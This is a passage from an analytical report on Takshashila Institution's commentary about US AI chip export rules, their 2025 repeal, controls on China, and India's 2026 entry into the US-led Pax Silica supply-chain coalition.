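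| Route | Limit, in H100-equivalents | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| **Approved company** | 100,000 per company in 2025, rising to 320,000 in total by 2027 | US approval, strict security standards, no reliance on Chinese suppliers |
| **Ordinary licence** | 50,000 for all of India until 2027, or 100,000 with a government agreement | First come, first served |
| **Small order** | 1,700 per company per year | No licence; not for training the most advanced models |

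A fourth route, an older approval scheme from 2007, existed on paper, but the framework did not explain whether India could still use it.

Sahu and Rao compared these limits with the 10,000 to 18,000 chips that the IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI programme, planned to install across the country. By that measure, India had plenty of room. Takshashila's later post on the repeal, *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India*, agreed that India could have bought all the chips it wanted for the next few years, but argued that the rules could have harmed India even if it never reached a quota. Foreign companies run large engineering centres in India, and if those centres had to wait for American permission, the companies might put their best projects in a first-tier country. India would then lose investment, talent and some strategic autonomy.

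An American chip executive gave a different forecast at a Carnegie India meeting on 10 April 2025, saying that India would soon exceed the 50,000 cap (Chaudhuri and Mohanty, 2025, *The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative*). Demand was moving to newer chips, each of which counted as about three H100s, so India would reach the limit at roughly 17,000 of them. American cloud companies also could not place more than 7 per cent of their computing power in any one such country, which could hold back their plans for India.

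The executive worked for a company that wanted to sell more chips, but the arithmetic is sound. If the IndiaAI Mission had bought only the newest chips, its own target could have used up the national cap. Takshashila's comparison also left out most private demand. But approved companies could buy far more than 50,000 chips outside the cap, so the disagreement depends on how readily Washington would have approved them. Sahu and Rao thought approval implausible without assurances between the two governments. This was never tested, because the Trump administration repealed the framework shortly before 15 May 2025, when companies would have had to comply with it.

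Takshashila's April 2026 paper on chip sales to China is less careful on this point. It states that the framework would have capped India's imports at 50,000 H100-equivalents, the reading that Sahu and Rao had set out to correct.

### One tool for four goals

Kotasthane's objection to the framework drew on the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen's rule that a government needs at least as many policy tools as it has separate goals. The framework used export controls to pursue four goals: keeping America's lead in AI, managing security risks, letting American companies sell abroad and serving foreign policy. These goals conflict, since a tighter limit on India might make smuggling to China harder but would also reduce Nvidia's sales and offend a partner.

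CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes a rule that included quotas, security standards and company approvals, and that covered cloud computing and the trained parameters of AI models as well as chips. The conflict was real, but a government could in principle have loosened the quotas for India and kept the security standards. Participants at Carnegie India's meeting wanted roughly that. They accepted the aim of stopping smuggling and asked Washington to set limits by population, use of AI and friendliness to the United States.

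Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that repealing the general rule and replacing it with separate deals would leave American officials with dozens of negotiations and thousands of licensing decisions, more than they could handle.

Takshashila's post welcomed the repeal. It argued that the government should reconsider buying chips itself and turn to other priorities, since Indian companies could now buy the chips they needed. It still supported developing a basic ability to make AI chips in India, but expressed doubt that the country could do so quickly with foreign software and machinery. It opposed a bill in the US Congress that would require location tracking in advanced chips, and favoured an international consensus built on open standards and voluntary disclosure.

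The advice on procurement does not fit well with the rest. If Washington can impose a quota in January and drop it in May, a government stock of chips offers some protection against such changes. The institution itself later described this volatility as a strategic risk.

Some of the post's reasoning also rested on the state of AI in May 2025. The post said there had been no recent leap in models' intelligence. It expected attention to shift to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks, and expected running models to matter more than training them and to need less advanced chips. Attention did shift to agents, but models have also improved dramatically since then. By April 2026 the American company Anthropic had delayed the public release of its Mythos model because it could attack software, and Takshashila's paper that month warned that India's systems were exposed too. The claim that less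 advanced chips would be enough was doubtful even when the post appeared, since Carnegie India's executive had said a month earlier that agents were driving demand for the newest ones.

By June 2026 the White House had also applied export-control powers to an Anthropic AI model that customers use over the internet, according to Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent*. Access to chips alone may therefore not be enough for India.

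### The rules after the repeal

When Washington repealed the framework, it kept the October 2022 controls on China and their October 2023 expansion, which added licensing requirements for groups of countries in Central Asia and the Middle East. It also issued guidance that affects Indian companies more directly. A company in any country risks American penalties if it uses certain Huawei AI chips without permission, or if it supplies computing power that it has reason to suspect will train models for Chinese firms.

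The rules on which chips China may buy then changed repeatedly. In April 2025 Washington banned sales of Nvidia's H20 to China, which cost the company $5.5 billion. It lifted the ban in July, and Beijing then told large Chinese companies to stop buying the chip. In January 2026 Trump let Nvidia sell a stronger chip, the H200, to Chinese buyers that Washington had approved, provided that the US government received a 25 per cent surcharge. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argued that such reversals disrupt the industrial plans of American allies, especially the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan.

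As of late April 2026 Washington had not finalised a replacement for the worldwide framework, so India faced no national quota, though it may yet face something similar. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes what appears to be a draft American rule, under which a project buying more than 1,000 chips would probably need US government approval before it could apply for a licence. When India and the United States reached an interim trade deal in February 2026, Business Today's *Geopolitics of GPUs* (2026) traced Indian buyers' anxiety over chip supplies to India's earlier placement in the second tier.

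### Does denying chips work?

Two Takshashila papers of 2026 argue that American controls on China will fail in the long run. Goswami's February paper sorts past controls by the strength of the countries imposing them, and by the target countries' research capacity and ability to find other partners. India had both research capacity and partners when the West denied it rocket technology, and it became a cheap and competitive launcher of satellites. In nuclear technology it had the scientists but few partners, so mastering the fuel cycle took decades and cost a great deal. North Korea had neither the capacity nor the partners in advanced chips and remains decades behind.

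Goswami likens China's case to that of India's space programme. He expects the chip controls to hold China back for about three to five years, and predicts that by 2030 Chinese chips will be good enough for most civilian and military uses. He expects controls on AI to work even less well because software and ideas spread easily.

Goswami's own evidence on computing is less encouraging. The United States restricted supercomputer sales to India in the 1990s. India has since installed 37 machines, but only about half their content is Indian and the best ranks 75th in the world. Chips are surely closer to supercomputers than to rockets. China may do better because it has far more money than India had, but Goswami's grid does not measure money. He also describes the controls inconsistently, in one place as combining strong control with close cooperation among allies and in another as suffering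 from cooperation that is "not very smooth".

The April paper on selling chips to China grants that the controls have worked in a narrow sense. China's leading chipmaker was stuck at 7 nanometres while TSMC had moved to 3. But Chinese companies such as DeepSeek still built competitive AI models, by using chips more efficiently and drawing on abundant electricity and engineers. The Takshashila Institution concludes that denying China chips no longer denies it AI. This goes somewhat further than the evidence, since the paper also accepts that a shortage of computing power probably constrains some Chinese firms. It is unknown how much better their models would be with unlimited Nvidia chips.

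The paper is strongest on where India's interests differ from America's. India buys chips and models and builds services on top of them, so it gains from several suppliers. For security reasons, its government won't use Huawei's AI chips, but Indian companies can download open Chinese models and run them on other hardware. The paper therefore advises India to stay out of any coalition that restricts such models. It makes an exception for defence, intelligence and critical infrastructure, because a hidden trigger planted in a model during training can survive later adjustment.

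That is an argument for open models more than for selling chips to China, and the paper acknowledges that India would get Chinese models either way. Its case for chip sales is that they keep Nvidia strong. In 2023 Kotasthane had observed that governments no longer tried to manage rivals by keeping them dependent on their products. The 2026 paper regards this as an American mistake. It argues that China, cut off from Nvidia, will build substitutes that eventually take revenue from the company, leaving India with a weaker supplier that has less commercial reason to offer reliable terms. But it seems at least as likely that losing Chinese customers would give Nvidia more reason to court Indian ones, and more chips to sell them.

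The paper's advice to India does not depend on that prediction. It recommends that India fund open-source software that lets AI programs run on different makers' chips, since most Indian engineers now work with Nvidia's software, CUDA, and switching is costly. Funding such software would be much cheaper than subsidising fabs. It also recommends that India negotiate guaranteed amounts of computing power through Pax Silica.

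## December 2025 to December 2026: India and Pax Silica

On 12 December 2025 the United States and a group of partners met in Washington to launch Pax Silica, a US-led coalition for securing the AI supply chain. India was not among them but joined ten weeks later. Kotasthane wrote three posts about this for Takshashila, first playing down India's absence and later setting out what India could gain as a member.

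### What the governments signed

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, launched the Pax Silica coalition. Business Standard's *India signs US-led Pax Silica declaration to secure AI supply chains* (2026) calls it the State Department's flagship initiative on AI and supply-chain security. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025) includes the full text of the coalition's short founding declaration. The signatories encourage partnerships along the whole supply chain, from energy and minerals refining to chips, data centres, AI models and software. They intend to cooperate in protecting sensitive technologies and to act against dumping and overcapacity, a common complaint about China, which the declaration does not name. They will also "endeavor to provide" trusted partners with access to the full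 range of AI technology.

The declaration has no budget, deadlines or quotas, and Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2025), described it as non-binding. The word "semiconductors" appears in it only once, but many Indian commentators took it for a chip agreement. Bhandari (2026), in *India Signs the Pax Silica*, argued that it had always been more about AI.

The first seven countries to sign were the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the American technology think tank ITIF. India was the only Quad member missing. Swain pointed out in *Why India has no place in the ‘Pax Silica’ order* that the coalition included countries with far smaller populations and markets. *Inside the Tent*, in India's World, recalled that some commentators concluded that Washington had lost interest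 in India, and others that India mattered little in the chip industry.

Helberg explained that the United States had started with the "nucleus of semiconductor manufacturing". IANS's *US says India remains 'key partner' despite not joining Pax Silica* lists the examples he gave: Singapore, South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and the Netherlands. His explanation doesn't fit the list of signatories very well, because Taiwan and the Netherlands had not signed, while Australia, which has minerals but no large chip company, had.

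### Did the exclusion matter?

Kotasthane replied within days in the Takshashila Institution's *Pax Silica Minus India*, making six points. Three were about what India already had:

- **Design.** Nearly all of the 25 largest fabless companies have a design centre in India. Engineers in Bengaluru were probably designing the very chips the coalition wanted to secure, and a summit could not stop their knowledge from spreading within India.
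- **Plants.** Companies were building eight OSAT plants and one commercial fab in India. Kotasthane expected India to be manufacturing by the time the coalition's plans turned into action.
- **Business AI.** The investor Kai-Fu Lee distinguishes internet AI, which runs online consumer services, from enterprise AI, which companies use in their own operations. Kotasthane expected Indian software firms to install enterprise AI for clients around the world, and India itself to be a huge market.

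The others were about the coalition and the reasons for India's absence:

- **Gaps.** Without Taiwan, India, France and Germany, Pax Silica risked being a "paper tiger".
- **Tariffs.** Kotasthane guessed that India had probably declined to join until the United States dealt with its tariffs on Indian goods.
- **Precedent.** India was not a founding member of the Minerals Security Partnership, an American-led group formed in June 2022 to secure critical minerals, but joined a year later as its 14th member. Kotasthane expected the same to happen here, partly because chip companies with Indian centres would press for it.

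Until then, he advised, India should wait, watch and keep building.

Syed Akbaruddin, a former Indian ambassador to the United Nations, agreed that Washington had not snubbed India, but he thought the exclusion mattered. In NDTV's *India's Exclusion From US' Pax Silica Club Isn't A Snub*, he argued that countries that control the hard steps in a supply chain write the rules for everyone else. In a crisis they protect one another first, and outsiders face delays, extra paperwork and higher costs. He wrote that "markets get courted, but capability nodes get seats", and thought India was especially exposed because it was both a large market and a capable producer.

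Akbaruddin therefore wanted India to climb what he called the chokepoint ladder. He thought the quickest gains would come from processing and recycling critical minerals, for which the government had approved a ₹1,500 crore scheme, and from packaging chips, especially in the cluster of plants at Sanand in Gujarat. He cited the Minerals Security Partnership as evidence that a country can join late on good terms if it has built something useful in the meantime.

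Helberg's comments weaken the precedent for both of them. He said Pax Silica organises suppliers, while the minerals partnership was more concerned with buyers. India's large market is an obvious reason for a group of buyers to want it as a member, but a group of suppliers is more likely to ask what India makes.

In practice the two men gave similar advice, to build first and join later, but they disagreed about how much an outsider loses. In December 2025 Pax Silica had no rules and no benefits to withhold, so Kotasthane's argument was stronger for the time being. But his point about design proves less than he suggested, because it shows that American companies need Indian engineers, not that India's government has a say in what those companies may sell.

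### The invitation and the tariff question

India was soon in talks to join, and Helberg said in late December that it could do so in the first half of 2026 (Goel 2025, *India in talks with US to join Pax Silica*). In January the US ambassador, Sergio Gor, said that Washington would invite it. India signed on 20 February, the last day of the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. The two governments also signed a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership there, according to Outlook India's *Will India Join The AI High Table With Pax Silica?* India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, attended the ceremony. Bhandari had expected India to join eventually, but not so quickly.

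Kotasthane wrote in the Takshashila Institution's *India Formally Joins the Pax Silica* that he had predicted India would join once the trade deal was signed. He had been more tentative in December, when he introduced the tariff explanation with "I speculate". The timing fits his account, since India and the United States had reached their interim trade deal earlier in February.

Most of the other evidence suggests otherwise. Helberg told reporters in December that the trade talks were a "completely separate and parallel track", though an American official would have had reason to say that even if it were untrue. The sequence of events is more informative. According to Helberg, the United States chose the first group of countries, so India may have had nothing to decline, and Gor announced the invitation in January, before the trade deal.

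The tariff dispute also outlasted India's entry. PBS's *Rubio aims to rebuild trust between Washington and Delhi* reported in May 2026 that relations had fallen to their lowest point in over two decades, largely because of Trump's tariffs. Business Standard reported that the two sides were still fine-tuning a trade pact in late October. India therefore signed long before it had a full settlement, which makes it less likely that it had been holding out for one. The interim deal may well have made signing easier for Modi's government, but none of this shows that India turned down an invitation in December.

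### What Takshashila told India to do with membership

By February Kotasthane had adopted an argument close to Akbaruddin's. He wrote in the Takshashila Institution post that membership gives India a seat among the governments writing the rules for AI-age technology, and could also bring preferential access to computing power, AI models and markets. He listed six contributions India could make: chip design, manufacturing and assembly, business AI, a large market, minerals processing and skilled workers. *Inside the Tent* likewise presents India as a country the coalition cannot exclude, because so much of the thinking behind the technology happens there.

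This is a list of what India can offer, with little about what it should ask for in return. The institution's clearest demand, made in its April paper on chip sales to China, is for guaranteed amounts of computing power.

Kotasthane gave his fullest account that same month in an interview with *SPAN*, the US Embassy's magazine, and republished his answers in the Takshashila Institution's *Investigating the Potential of Pax Silica*. None of the eight questions was about what India might lose by joining. He still criticized the coalition, repeating that it had produced many vague announcements and little policy that anyone could carry out.

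He described the aim as a "trusted zone", much like one of Pai's bubbles of trust. The members would divide the work among themselves, and minerals, chip designs, AI models and data would move fairly freely between them. If one member's mine or factory failed, another's could make up some of the lost output. Together, the members would cover enough of each stage of the supply chain that no outsider could use a shortage to coerce them.

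Kotasthane preferred this to national subsidies, which he thought pay for fabs that governments want but customers may not. But the declaration does not stop members from subsidising their own fabs. The European Union signed it shortly after the Commission adopted a second Chips Act, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

His main worry was that the trusted zone could become a bloc. If the members and China each built a complete technology system, costs would rise and innovation would slow, perhaps without making anyone safer. He was "not sure the initiative has fully resolved it yet". He thought Pax Silica could provide useful spare capacity in minerals, energy and older generations of chips. For leading-edge chips, he expected either some fragmentation or little progress, because it may be physically impossible to duplicate the few suppliers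 of the most advanced machines and materials within a reasonable time.

### India's position, in numbers

India has some 30,000 chip design engineers, about 20 per cent of the world's total, who design nearly 3,000 chips a year, according to the Takshashila Institution interview. Besides the eight OSAT plants and the commercial fab, companies were building one fab for compound semiconductors, which use materials other than pure silicon. Kotasthane thought India would need about two decades of investment, starting with packaging and older chips, to become a credible manufacturer.

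He saw skilled workers as the quickest source of influence. The United States expects to be short of 300,000 engineers and 90,000 technicians by 2030. He argued that if the industry came to rely on Indian talent, India would have less to fear from relying on others for chips. But it is hard to see how India would use this influence. Most of the Indian engineers work for foreign companies, and a government that stopped them from working would hurt its own citizens first.

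Kotasthane himself identified the underlying weakness, which is that Indian companies own little of the intellectual property India's engineers create, and the countries where it is registered could restrict Indian firms in a dispute. This is hard to reconcile with his claim, later in the same interview, that interdependence is not a strategic vulnerability as long as the supply chain lies mainly among trusted partners. The United States, which leads the trusted group, is also the country best placed to restrict Indian chip designers.

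He had two doubts about execution. Important countries were still missing, above all Taiwan, and the members would find it hard to coordinate. To make the zone work, they would have to align their export controls, accept one another's standards and screen investments together, while lobbyists and voters at home demanded national results. He had foreseen much the same obstacle for the Quad in 2021.

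### The strategic autonomy objection

Critics of India's entry doubt that the United States will remain a trustworthy partner. Bharat Bhushan, a journalist writing in the *Asian Age*, asked what would happen to India's access if its relations with Washington worsened. He saw no protection for members then, and noted that the United States had threatened even South Korea and Japan with tariffs over chip exports to China. He also feared that coalition rules would push Indian developers towards certified American chips and cloud services, and might expose details of India's power grid.

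The declaration contains no certification scheme and no right to inspect anyone's grid, so those last fears were premature. But because it is non-binding, it also gives India no guarantee of access, which supports his main point.

Desai (2026), in *India Must Remain Strategically Autonomous in the Pax Silica Framework*, worried more about the terms of membership than about membership itself. Desai warned that India could fall into a "subcontractor trap", supplying workers, data and customers while Western companies kept the intellectual property and the advanced factories. Desai also wrote that an Indian company selling to Russia, for example, could comply with SCOMET, India's own list of controlled exports, and still face American penalties because its product contained American technology.

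That risk is real, but it predates Pax Silica. American export rules already applied to American technology abroad, including in TSMC's sales to Huawei, and they would still apply if India left. Membership increases the risk only if it leads Indian companies to use more American technology, which is one of its purposes. Desai is also wrong to credit Pax Silica with ending India's second-tier status, since Washington had repealed the tier system nine months before India joined.

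Desai proposes "networked strategic autonomy", in which India would stay in the coalition, use it to acquire skills, keep other partners and make its own decisions on export controls and data.

Takshashila's writers seem not to have answered the objection directly, but much of their advice is compatible with Desai's. Kotasthane wants more Indian-owned chip designs and more use of open hardware such as RISC-V, which would leave other governments with less to cut off. Takshashila's April warning against joining coalitions that restrict open AI models serves the same purpose. None of this would oblige Washington to keep supplying India. Bhandari addressed that problem more directly, arguing that the State Department should at least assure countries adopting American AI technology that it won't arbitrarily withdraw it. He expected India to keep hedging in any case.

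### Who belongs now

Pax Silica grew quickly in 2026. ITIF counted 25 signatories by August. The 24 below come from Business Standard's November list, with dates worked out from ITIF and Focus Taiwan (2026).

| Signed | Signatories |
|---|---|
| **December 2025** | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States |
| **Soon after, before India** | Greece, Qatar, United Arab Emirates |
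| **February to June 2026** | India (20 February), Finland, Norway, Philippines, Sweden |
| **Around the June 2026 summit** | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, European Union, Germany, Kazakhstan, Netherlands, Panama |

This fills most of the gaps Kotasthane had pointed out. Germany and the Netherlands, where ASML is based, have both signed. France is not listed separately, but the European Commission signed for the whole European Union. Taiwan takes part without signing. In January it agreed with the United States to "endorse the principles" of the declaration and to work closely with the signatories, Focus Taiwan reported.

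On 15 November a smaller group of ten countries signed a further agreement, the San Francisco Declaration. The signatories were India, Australia, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). They plan a joint list of technologies and supply chains that need more protection, and they proposed five working groups, including one on technology security. If that work leads to limits on Chinese open models, India will face the choice Takshashila's April paper warned about.

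In China, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accused the ten of building "an exclusive small circle". The objection is unsurprising from a Chinese state newspaper, but Kotasthane's fear of rival blocs depends partly on whether Beijing sees the coalition this way and responds with a bloc of its own.

### Projects and offers

The coalition has announced several projects, but there is little sign of spending. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. India Gazette's *Excited to partner India* reported that Helberg announced two projects in June: Pax Pass, a $50 million system to verify and speed up trusted cargo passing through Panama, and Foundry School, an advanced manufacturing training programme run with Stanford University.

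*Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), from the small American outlet Bureaucracy Times, searched public records but could not establish that the department had spent any of the $250 million, or that anyone had won the Panama contract by mid-November. It added that a failed search does not prove there was no award.

The most tangible plan is a technology hub in the Philippines, on a site the size of about 3,000 football fields. Maxwell (2026) reports in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* that tens of thousands of Filipinos have protested against it. Kotasthane had worried that voters would demand national benefits from international cooperation, but some voters in the Philippines do not want the project at all.

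US officials have praised India's potential as a partner but offered few specifics. At the June summit Helberg said India had "the potential to be a comprehensive partner" and mentioned chip manufacturing, minerals processing and support for software developers, but named no project or sum, according to IANS's *India a key tech partner, says US official after Pax Silica launch* (2026). He had also called India a "potential partner" in December, before it joined. Washington came closest to a funding commitment in November, when it set aside $10 million, to be shared between India and Southeast Asian countries, for recycling critical minerals, one of the fields Akbaruddin had recommended. Helberg was due back in India from 5 to 7 December to promote the coalition, according to Free Press Journal's *US Under Secretary Jacob Helberg To Visit India December 5-7* (2026).

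India's own plants are harder to assess. In December, February and April, Kotasthane gave the same figure of eight OSAT plants under construction, which shows little about how close any of them was to production. In June, according to IANS's *India-Us deepen AI, chip partnership* (2026), S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant in India's electronics and IT ministry, said that chip fabrication was "now becoming a reality", but he did not name a plant that was producing. Kotasthane had predicted that India would be manufacturing by the time Pax Silica's plans turned into action, and the coalition has moved slowly enough that he may still be right.
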